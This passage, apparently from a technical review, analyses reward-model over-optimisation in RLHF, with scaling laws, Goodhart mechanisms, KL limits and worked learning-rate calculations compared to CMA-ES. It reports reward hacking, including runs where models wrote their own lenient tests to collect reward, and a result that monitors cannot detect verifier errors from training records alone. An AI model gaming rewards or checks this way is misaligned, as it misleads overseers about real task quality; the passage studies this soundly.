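KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n in the experiment.

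One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, the top-scoring answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Gold scores on single questions vary like this, and the rise and fall is clear only in averages over many prompts.

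The gold model also rated the pothole above the sponge, so its scores are not human judgement either. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Since KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d = √KL. Measuring gold reward R from the average of the starting policy, they fitted

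best-of-n: R = d(α − βd),
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the gain falls off. Both differ between the two methods and can also vary with the reward model.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope of R is α − β ln d − β. Setting this to zero gives the peak at

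d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gold reward is βd. The curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always e times as far out as the peak, or about 7.4 times as far in KL.

For illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.5:

| Distance d | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

At 54.6 nats the policy is no better than when it started, and beyond that it is worse.

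Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. The best-of-n formula also passed a stricter test: they settled on it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

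With larger proxy reward models, the gold reward peaked at a higher KL. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a KL of 7.4 nats to 20 nats and raise the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

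Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest possible gain in reward for each amount of KL and compared it with what common methods achieve on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL, while PPO and two other training methods fell well short. Evidently, a policy can change in many ways that increase KL without affecting the reward. We therefore can't infer a safe KL for one method from a safe KL for another.

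The same rise and fall appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and its relatives, which train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes this way to summarise Reddit posts, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences between the models' summaries and human-written ones. Quality rose with KL and then fell. With a loose KL constraint, most runs were at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

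Gao's reinforcement-learning formula and a parabola in d both fitted these results well, so the hump is better established than its exact formula.

### Selecting on noise and leaving the training data

To explain why gold reward falls instead of just rising more slowly than the proxy, Gao and colleagues use two terms from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the ways a measure fails once it becomes a target.

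Regressional Goodhart is the effect of selecting on independent noise. If the proxy score is the true quality X plus an unrelated error Z, a response with a very high proxy score probably has both high quality and a lucky error. When X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with proxy score c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

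With equal variances, average true quality is half the proxy score, so responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1 and those that score 4 have an average quality of 2. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but average quality keeps rising with the score. The same holds approximately if Z is not normal but stays within a very narrow range. Under these assumptions, regressional error alone cannot make true quality fall as the proxy score rises.

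Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward, and hence most of β, to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy reward model fails on responses unlike its training data, such as ever-longer answers. They link regressional error to the gap between proxy and gold reward already present in the α term.

Regressional error is the type of error that resembles noise in CMA-ES. The same calculation gives the first term of the progress formula for the noisy sphere, cσ\*²/√(σ\*² + s\*²). The selected candidates lead by c standard deviations of the observed score, or c√(σ\*² + s\*²), and a fraction σ\*²/(σ\*² + s\*²) of that lead is real. The product of these two quantities is the first term. In both cases, noise reduces the gain from selection but does not reverse it.

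Optimising against a reward model resembles running CMA-ES on a noisy objective for a single round of selection, but not over many. The noise in CMA-ES is new in every round, whereas a reward model overrates the same response each time, so training keeps making that response more probable.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of the result about independent noise for other distributions. It assumes that error and true reward are independent, that both have light tails (extreme values are at least exponentially rare), and that true reward has no upper limit. Under these assumptions, true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

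This result fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a score of 10,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises the average proxy reward by about 100, yet the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, which even a tight limit would allow. True quality hardly changes, because the other 99% of responses are as before.

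Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They therefore suggest that dependence between error and quality, rather than heavy tails, explains the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Such a fall is possible even if the error averages zero at every level of quality.

Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are poor, with a true quality of 0. The error averages zero for both groups, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for good responses and 2 for poor ones. Keeping only the responses above some proxy score gives these results:

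| Minimum proxy score | Share of kept responses that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.05% |

Mild selection helps, but strong selection picks almost only poor responses with large errors in their reward-model scores. Multiplicative noise can distort the ranking in CMA-ES for the same reason, although repeated evaluation is a remedy in that case.

This example produces a hump even though no response leaves the training data, so the shape of Gao's curves is not enough to show that extremal error caused them. Kwa and colleagues also do not explain why responses with large errors should tend to be poor. Both explanations assume fixed error.

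### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty, which penalises distance from the starting policy, and found that gold reward depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. The penalty made training settle at a lower KL, an effect they compare to early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's implicit penalty on the size of each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit KL penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

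Gao and colleagues did not test a lower learning rate, but their results suggest that it would delay the peak in gold reward without changing its height, if it slowed the growth of d and left the curve of gold reward against d unchanged. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates. Suppose d grows by 0.01 per update in the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5. Gold reward then peaks at 1.36 after 272 updates and is back to zero after 739. If a lower learning rate cuts the growth to 0.001 per update, gold reward reaches the same peak after about 2,720 updates and returns to zero after about 7,390. The slower run leaves more time to stop near the peak, but recognising the peak still requires a measure of quality other than the proxy.

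Later experiments broadly show that a penalty can prevent the fall in gold reward, though it sometimes lowers the final reward. When Coste and colleagues trained policies with PPO against single reward models and 25% wrong labels, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which clearly lowered the final gold reward. When they instead took the lowest score from five reward models, or subtracted a term for the models' disagreement, a coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of reward.

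Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-model test in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using newer models of one to two billion parameters. They trained each policy for 600 updates with a fairly weak KL penalty of 0.005. Gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, while proxy reward kept rising. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward.

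Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preventing a fall in gold reward. In one run with a penalty of 0.001, it dropped 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, and under penalties of 0.01 and 0.05 it dropped at most 0.007. This is weak evidence because the drop across all their runs ranged from 0 to 0.10.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a better trade-off between KL and gold reward when the penalty weakens during training than when it stays fixed. This suggests that the curve of gold reward against KL can move, so the comparison with early stopping may hold only for fixed penalties, or only for some training set-ups.

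A distance limit also depends on the reward model being reliable near the starting policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example with one case where this holds and one where it fails. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. If the proxy overrates outputs that are initially rare, true reward rises to about 0.67 before falling to 0.40 under stronger optimisation. If the proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, true reward declines from the start. Stopping early limits the loss in this second case, but the starting policy is still better than any optimised one.

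*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that training under a tighter KL limit still optimises the same faulty reward, but over a smaller set of policies.

### How far a given amount of preference data allows

More comparisons make a reward model more accurate, so they should let a policy move farther before its gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance, and that beyond that number, more data improved the gold reward. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it. Collecting new comparisons during training and refitting the reward model should also help.

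In experiments by Wang and colleagues, training the proxy on more comparisons narrowed the gap between proxy and gold gains at a fixed distance. With best-of-64, a distance of about 3.2 nats, 42% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward when the proxy had trained on 5,000 comparisons. That share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and to 17% with 80,000.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. True rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible responses are suitable answers to any given prompt. For a policy that has M comparisons to learn from and stays within K nats of the reference policy, they prove that

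gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The two quantities inside the minimum come from separate arguments. The first limits the gain by distance from the reference policy, which in this model chooses without regard to reward. A policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the same expression for the exact maximum when rewards are normally distributed.

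The second argument is that the amount of data limits how much a policy can improve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are suitable for a new prompt. In this model the data carry no information about any other response, so a policy can at best pick the best of those 2pM. The best of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above the average. Random label errors don't change this bound, but they make it harder to reach.

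For example, if p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, then 1 + 2pM = 601 and its logarithm is about 6.4. The useful KL budget is then 6.4 nats, roughly the KL of best-of-1,600, and the gain is at most 3.6σ. Increasing the KL further cannot raise this bound without more data, and doubling M adds only about 0.7 nats to the budget.

The weak point of such a calculation is p, which nobody can measure directly. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a stylised indication of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The budget would be 8.7 nats with p = 0.01 and 4.1 nats with p = 0.0001. The bound also levels off at the budget without falling, so it describes how much a policy can gain but not why gold reward declines afterwards.

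To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. If data are the limiting factor, this peak should rise linearly with √(ln M).

For the smallest proxy, a line in √(ln M), the predicted form, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak. A line in √M explained 80.3% and a line in M explained 57.1%, so the returns to extra data diminish fast. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference from the predicted form. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) fit best when the labels were free of noise. When random noise changed a third of the labels, √(ln M) still explained about 95% or more of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

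These experiments support the predicted height of the peak more directly than they support the stopping rule. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates an ideal KL-penalised policy. PPO uses KL much less efficiently, so a budget of 6.4 nats should not be read as a setting for a PPO run.

The rule sets a distance, and it does not include the learning rate or the number of updates. A policy that moves 6.4 nats in a hundred updates therefore has the same bound on its gain as one that takes ten thousand updates to move that far.

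## One search under random error and under fixed error: a worked calculation

This section uses a small invented example to calculate exactly how a lower learning rate affects over-optimisation. The example has one variable, so readers can check every result by hand, and it puts random error and fixed error into the same search.

### The set-up

The search distribution is a Gaussian whose variance stays at 1 and whose mean m starts at 0. The true loss is ½(m − 1)², so the best mean is 1 and the loss at the start is 0.5. The search follows a proxy loss instead, ½(m − 3)², which is lowest at 3. Each update is

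new m = m + η(3 − m + ξ),

where 3 − m is the natural-gradient step on the proxy loss, and ξ is random error with mean zero and variance 4, drawn afresh each time. It stands for both noisy scores and the scatter that comes from sampling only a few candidates.

The fixed error is the difference between the two losses, 4 − 2m. It falls by 2 for each unit increase in m, which makes larger values of m look better than they are.

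### Where the search settles

On average, each update multiplies the distance between m and 3 by 1 − η, so the average of m approaches 3 at any of the learning rates used here. Each update also multiplies the variance V of m by (1 − η)² and adds 4η² of fresh noise. The variance stops changing when V = (1 − η)²V + 4η², which gives

V = 4η/(2 − η).

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for noisy gradient descent on any one-dimensional quadratic. The paper uses it to explain why training at a constant learning rate keeps fluctuating around the optimum.

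The expected true loss is half the average squared distance from 1. In the long run the average of m is 2 too high, so the loss is

½(2² + V) = 2 + 2η/(2 − η).

If the proxy were accurate and had its optimum at 1, only the second term would remain.

| Learning rate η | Long-run true loss, proxy optimum at 3 | Long-run true loss, proxy optimum at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.05 | 2.051 | 0.051 |
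| 0.005 | 2.005 | 0.005 |

With the accurate proxy, lowering the learning rate turns a search that ends worse than it started into one that ends almost exactly at the optimum. With the biased proxy, all three searches end with at least four times their starting loss. Lowering η shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first.

Averaging m over time has the same limitation. Hu and colleagues analyse an exponential moving average, which smooths the search's output without changing the search. If η is 0.5 and the average keeps 90% of its old value at each update, the variance falls from 1.33 to 0.19 by their formula. The true loss falls from 2.667 to 2.093, which is still above 2.

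*On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients* (Ajalloeian and Stich, 2020) proves a general version for gradients that contain both a bias and zero-mean noise. For a class of functions that includes bowl-shaped quadratics, it shows that the final error is at most the sum of a noise term proportional to the learning rate and a bias term independent of the learning rate. With the numbers used here, the bound is 2 + 2η, somewhat looser than the exact result.

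Their analysis also shows that the effect of the bias depends on its form. If the bias is always smaller than the true gradient and vanishes along with it, the search still reaches the true optimum. A proxy that halved every true difference would have this kind of bias. They also describe a loss that is a bowl near its optimum and a straight line of slope 1 farther out, with a bias of 2 in the gradient, the same size as in the example here. A search that starts on the straight part moves away from the optimum for ever at any learning rate, though more slowly at a lower one.

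The clean split into two terms relies on the losses being quadratic. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) shows that, for a quadratic, the long-run average lies exactly at the optimum of the function being optimised. For other functions, it can be off by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate. A lower rate also reduces this shift, but that brings the search closer to the proxy's optimum, not necessarily to the true one.

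### Passing the true optimum

The search with the biased proxy passes through good values of m on its way to 3. After t updates the average of m is 3(1 − (1 − η)ᵗ), which reaches 1 when (1 − η)ᵗ = 2/3.

| Learning rate η | Updates until the average of m reaches 1 | Standard deviation of m at that point | Expected true loss at that point | Last update with an expected loss below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
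| 0.05 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.029 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 81 | 0.07 | 0.003 | 218 |

At η = 0.5 the first update already takes the average to 1.5, and the expected true loss rises immediately, to 0.625.

A low learning rate therefore helps a developer who can tell when to stop. Suppose the developer measures the true loss every ten updates and keeps the best m. At η = 0.05 the best checkpoint comes at update 10, with an expected loss of 0.054. At η = 0.005 it comes at update 80, with an expected loss of 0.003. Some of this advantage comes from checking ten times as often for the same amount of progress. If the developer checks the slower search only every 100 updates, its best checkpoint has an expected loss of 0.020, still better than 0.054.

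The timing also changes with the learning rate in real training runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks in which a model could earn full reward by exploiting a loophole, for instance by writing its own lenient tests. It defines the onset of reward hacking as the first update at which at least half of the sampled answers exploited the loophole. From the same starting model, changing the learning rate changed the onset. The paper's simulator of these runs scales each update by the learning rate, and it reproduced the shift in onset at learning rates not used to fit it, as expected if the learning rate mainly sets how fast a run moves along a similar path. The timing is far less regular than in the worked example, though, since runs with identical settings reached the onset at different updates.

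In a smaller simulation, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026, *Verifier Errors in RLVR*) removed the randomness by using exact gradients. They compared learning rates η from 0.025 to 0.4 at equal values of η times the number of updates. The probabilities of right answers and of wrong answers that earn reward were nearly the same at every rate. Even at 0.4, these probabilities differed by only around 0.01 from the limiting path for very small steps.

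As with the gold-reward curves, stopping in time requires information that is not in the proxy. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computing platform on which 60% of RLHF runs eventually over-optimised and the rest kept improving. A rule that stopped a run after two successive falls in a separate quality evaluation caught 99% of the over-optimised runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the others. A rule that waited for the training loss to level off caught 38% and wrongly stopped 25%. The rise and fall in quality was built into the simulator, so these figures are weak evidence of how easy a real peak is to detect. The training loss was a poor substitute for the quality evaluation because it levelled off at about the same stage in both kinds of run.

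Knowing how wrong the proxy could be would also help. In the worked example, the proxy's slope exceeds the true slope by 2. Someone who knew that the excess could not be more than 2 would stop when the proxy's slope, 3 − m, had fallen to 2, at m = 1. With a more cautious limit of 2.5, they would stop at m = 0.5 and accept a true loss of 0.125. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for small decision problems. Its stopping method provably avoids the fall in true reward, given a limit on the angle between the proxy and true reward functions. The fall occurred in only 19.3% of the paper's experiments. It would not occur in the worked example either if the proxy's optimum lay between 0 and 1.

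A learning rate that decays fast enough can also stop the search early. If the rates are small and add up to ln 1.5, about 0.405, the average of m settles near 1. But this sum limits the total distance the search can move, and choosing it requires knowing where the true optimum is. Standard convergence conditions, which Hu and colleagues restate, require the rates to have an infinite sum. This rules out stopping early, which would be a failure if the proxy were accurate.

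### The SNR rule with a biased proxy

LRA-CMA-ES adjusts its learning rate η, which is at most 1, to move the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the proposed updates toward 1.4η. In the example, the proposed updates have mean 3 − m and variance 4, so their SNR is (3 − m)²/4.

| Mean m | True loss | SNR | Learning rate under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
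| 2.5 | 1.125 | 0.0625 | 0.045 |
| 2.9 | 1.805 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

At m = 1 the true gradient is zero and any movement makes the result worse. Yet the rule allows a learning rate of 0.71, which moves the average of m to 2.43 in one update. The rate becomes small only near m = 3, where it helps the search settle accurately on the wrong answer. With an accurate proxy, the SNR would be (1 − m)²/4, and the same rule would slow the search at m = 1.

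These are the rates the rule aims for, and the real controller would lag behind them.

A cleverer rule using the same information could not do better in general. A second problem could have the same proxy but a true optimum at 3. Given the same random errors, the search would produce the same updates, SNR estimates and learning rates in both problems. Slowing down at 1 would be right in the first problem but wrong in the second, and no rule could distinguish them from the search record.

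Moya and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a program that accepts every right answer and may also accept some wrong ones. The full training record has the same probability distribution whether or not any accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor can detect the errors from that record alone. They also prove that no controller that uses only this record can be guaranteed to make wrong accepted answers rarer without also making right ones rarer.

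### Fixed error that varies over short distances

A fixed error that rises and falls over short distances can still cancel between neighbouring candidates, because a search distribution covers many candidates at once. This is true even though rescoring any one candidate would give the same error.

For a ripple cos(kx), where a larger k means a shorter wavelength, the average over a Gaussian with mean m and variance v is

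exp(−k²v/2) × cos(km).

The exponential is the fraction of the ripple that survives.

| k | Wavelength | Variance v | Fraction that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2π | 1 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 2π | 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Suppressing the long ripple as thoroughly as the short one would require a variance of about 490, and most candidates would then lie far from any good solution. No variance would suppress the straight-line error in the worked example, because averaging leaves its slope unchanged at every width.

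Nomura and colleagues analyse a case with short ripples, the one-dimensional Rastrigin function,

f(x) = 10 + x² − 10 cos(2πx).

One can read x² as the true loss, apart from a constant, and the cosine as fixed error. Using the function value itself in place of ranks, they derive how the mean and variance change as the learning rate approaches zero:

dm/dt = −2mv − 20πv sin(2πm) exp(−2π²v),
dv/dt = −2v² − 40π²v² cos(2πm) exp(−2π²v).

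The factor exp(−2π²v) is the surviving fraction for k = 2π. Both terms in the first equation contain v, so their relative size depends on 2m, the pull towards the optimum at 0, and 20π sin(2πm) exp(−2π²v), the ripple's pull. At m = 3 the pull towards the optimum is 6, while the ripple's pull nearby can reach 42 if v is 0.02 but only 0.003 if v is 0.5. If the variance were held at 0.02, the mean would come to rest at about 2.98 for any small learning rate. If the variance were held at 0.5, the mean would go to 0.

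But the variance changes during the search. While the ripple is negligible, the equations reduce to dm/dt = −2mv and dv/dt = −2v², so m and v shrink in proportion. Once v falls below about 0.19, the averaged function develops a dip near 1. A search that starts at m = 3 and v = 2 has reached m = 0.29 by then, which is past the dip. One that starts at m = 3 and v = 0.5 has only reached about 1.14, so it gets trapped in the dip, even though the ripple was negligible at the start. This rough calculation agrees with the paths that Nomura and colleagues plot from m = 3 with starting variances between 0.02 and 2. The paths with large starting variances reach the optimum, while others end elsewhere.

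### Width and learning rate

Width and learning rate both affect how far the mean moves. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with a Directional-Gaussian-Smoothing Evolution Strategy* (2020) describes standard evolution strategies as optimising a smoothed version of the objective, with the width σ controlling the smoothing. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) gives a formula in which the learning rate and the variance multiply the gradient of the smoothed objective.

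A variance of 0.5 with η = 0.01 and a variance of 0.02 with η = 0.25 therefore both move the mean by 0.005 times that gradient. But the first search follows a function with almost no ripple, while the second follows one that keeps two-thirds of the ripple, and changing the learning rate cannot remove this difference.

The learning rate also matters when no candidates are sampled and there is therefore no random error. Nomura and colleagues stepped the two Rastrigin equations forward from m = 3 and v = 2 by the Euler method, in which each step follows the current rates of change for a time equal to the learning rate η. They used learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.01. At the lower rates, m and v stayed close to the exact solution, while at higher rates they strayed from it and tended to get stuck in local optima. A wide distribution averages out the ripple, and a low learning rate keeps m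 and v close to the path where this averaging works.

LRA-CMA-ES combines the two effects, since it increases σ whenever it lowers the mean's learning rate. Nomura and colleagues also cite Miyazawa and Akimoto's hypothesis that small learning rates help on functions like this one by keeping the step size large. The success of LRA-CMA-ES on the Rastrigin function is therefore not evidence that a low learning rate alone removes fixed error.

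A reward model's error about one choice of words resembles a short ripple. A policy that spreads its probability over many wordings averages over such errors. The reward model's general preference for long answers resembles the straight slope, which averaging does not remove. The wording errors can return if training concentrates the policy on a few responses, just as the ripple returns when v shrinks.

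## Per-step and total limits in gradient-based policy training

The learning rate, the KL bound in TRPO and the clipping in PPO are per-step limits, which restrict how far the policy moves in one update. With a fixed reward model, they mainly change how soon over-optimisation occurs. A total limit restricts how far the policy ends up from the reference policy, and only a penalty on that distance keeps constraining the policy however long training lasts.

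### A KL bound on every update

MORE (model-based relative entropy stochastic search) links evolution strategies to policy training. Like CMA-ES, it samples candidates from a Gaussian. It fits a quadratic model f̂ to their scores and chooses the Gaussian that maximises the average of f̂, subject to a limit ε on the KL divergence from the current one. Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2024), in *Robust Black-Box Optimization for Stochastic Search and Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the limit stops the search from over-exploiting an approximate model. Without constraints, the search distribution would collapse onto the model's optimum after one round. MORE also sets a lower limit on the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread.

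Leaving the entropy limit aside, the update is

new p(x) ∝ p(x) exp(f̂(x)/κ),

where κ is whatever number makes the KL divergence equal ε. Suppose the search distribution has mean 0 and variance 1, and f̂(x) = −½(x − 3)², which is highest at 3. With κ = 9, the mean moves to 0.3 and the variance falls to 0.9, a change of about 0.048 nats.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) applies the same idea to neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, first prove that an update improves the average reward by at least

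estimated gain − C × KL, with C = 4Aγ/(1 − γ)².

Here KL is the largest divergence in any situation the policy may face, A is the largest amount by which one action can do better or worse than the policy's average, and γ is the discount on future reward. With A = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so updates that followed the formula would hardly change the policy. TRPO instead maximises the estimated gain while keeping the average KL divergence from the previous policy below a fixed δ, which was 0.01 nats in the experiments with simulated robots. TRPO learned every robot task, while a natural-gradient method with a tuned but fixed step size failed to make two of the robots hop or walk forward. CMA-ES did poorly on the larger networks.

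TRPO's guarantee of steady improvement applies to the reward the algorithm receives. In RLHF that is the proxy reward, so the true reward can fall while the proxy reward steadily improves.

TRPO's limit also does not adjust for noise in the gradient estimate. When the estimated gain is nearly linear in the parameters, the best permitted update lies at the edge of the trust region. The policy then moves by about δ nats whether the estimate is accurate or mostly random, whereas LRA-CMA-ES would slow down in the noisy case.

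### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

PPO replaces the KL bound with a simpler device. Let ρ be the probability of an action (for a language model, a token) under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the data. The advantage A is now an estimate of how much better that action was than average. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

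min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

typically with ε = 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability reaches 0.12.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares settings on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training without any limit scored −0.39. Clipping scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70 with ε at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the tightest limit was not the best. The simulator supplied the reward, so these scores show that clipping stabilises training, but they don't test whether it protects against a faulty reward model.

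Clipping does not always limit how far the policy moves. Right after sampling, the new and old policies are identical and every ρ is 1, so if training makes only one gradient step per batch, clipping never takes effect and the learning rate is the only per-step limit. With several steps per batch, clipping only removes the incentive to push a token's ρ further, and steps that raise the probability of other tokens can still carry it past the boundary. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that clipping does not bound the KL divergence.

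Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipping. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It also adds a KL penalty to the loss, which in the original version penalises divergence from the reference policy. Some variants use a recent policy instead. For example, the GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) penalises divergence from the policy that generated the latest batch. Without this penalty, the baseline's error rose during training on a task with rare rewards.

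| Limit | What it restricts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Change in the network's weights | Per-step |
| KL bound in MORE and TRPO | Divergence from the previous distribution | Per-step |
| Clipping in PPO and GRPO | Ratio of new to old token probabilities | Per-step, not strict |
| KL penalty towards the reference policy | Divergence from the reference policy | Total, not strict |
| KL penalty towards the latest sampling policy | Divergence from that policy | Per-step, not strict |

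A setting called "the KL coefficient" can therefore be either kind of limit, depending on which policy the penalty refers to.

### How small updates add up

Suppose each update moves the policy by a KL of 0.001 nats. If 100 updates all point the same way, the policy moves 100 times as far as it does in one update. KL grows with the square of the distance, so the total is 100² × 0.001 = 10 nats. If the updates point in independent random directions, their squared lengths add, and the total is about 0.1 nats.

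Real updates mix the two. If a share a of each update's average squared length comes from a constant direction and the rest is random, the expected divergence after n updates is

0.001 × (n²a + n(1 − a)).

| Share in a constant direction | KL after 100 updates (nats) | KL after 1,000 updates (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 101 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 11 |
| 0% | 0.1 | 1 |

The calculation treats the policy like a Gaussian of constant width, so the largest figures are only illustrative. It does show that the constant part, however small, eventually exceeds the random part. This takes about 1/SNR updates, where SNR = a/(1 − a).

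Halving the length of every update cuts its KL from 0.001 to 0.00025 nats. Covering the same distance in a constant direction then takes 200 updates instead of 100, and the total KL from that movement is still 10 nats. The KL from random movement falls from 0.1 to 0.05 nats. Smaller updates therefore reduce random movement, but not the effect of a fixed error in the reward model, which is part of the movement in a constant direction.

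Gao and colleagues saw KL grow roughly quadratically without a KL penalty. Updates with a shared direction would explain this, since updates in random directions would make KL grow linearly. However, random updates that grew longer during training could also bend the curve upwards, so the curve does not prove that the updates shared a direction. Even if they did, that direction may not have been a good one.

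The update formula in MORE gives an exact version of the argument. Applying it n times with the same f̂ multiplies the starting distribution by exp(n f̂/κ). The best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ is likewise the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/τ). Therefore, n updates, each with a penalty κ on distance from the previous distribution, give the same result as one update with a penalty κ/n on distance from the starting distribution, and κ/n approaches zero as n grows.

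In the example with κ = 9, the mean is at 0.3 after one update, 1.5 after nine and 2.7 after 81. If the true optimum is at 1, as in the worked calculation in the last section, the search passes it. A penalty that pulls the mean towards the start holds it at 3/(1 + τ) indefinitely, at any learning rate low enough for the search to settle. Setting τ = 2 happens to put the mean at 1. But with an accurate proxy whose optimum was at 1, the same penalty would leave the mean at one third. So a total limit can prevent over-optimisation, but choosing its strength requires information about how wrong the proxy is.

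MORE avoids most of this problem by refitting f̂ to new evaluations of the real objective as the search moves. The equivalent in RLHF is to collect new human comparisons during training and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that distances d = √KL add across rounds and that α and β in their formula stay constant. Splitting a distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would then raise the final gold reward by βd ln k. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.72, four rounds would add about 1.9 to a gold reward of 1.36. They did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when k is large. Splitting the same distance into more updates against one reward model would not produce this gain.

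### Gao's remark about PPO

Gao and colleagues could not explain why PPO's implicit per-step penalty seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty. They note that the implicit penalty makes KL from the starting policy grow much more slowly. No experiment seems to have distinguished between the possible explanations below.

The simplest explanation is that, after the same number of updates, the slower policy was at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL.

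Smaller updates may also reduce random movement, which increases KL without improving the reward. A policy with less random movement should therefore have a higher gold reward at the same KL. By the calculation above, this effect is small over a long training run unless the updates are almost entirely noise.

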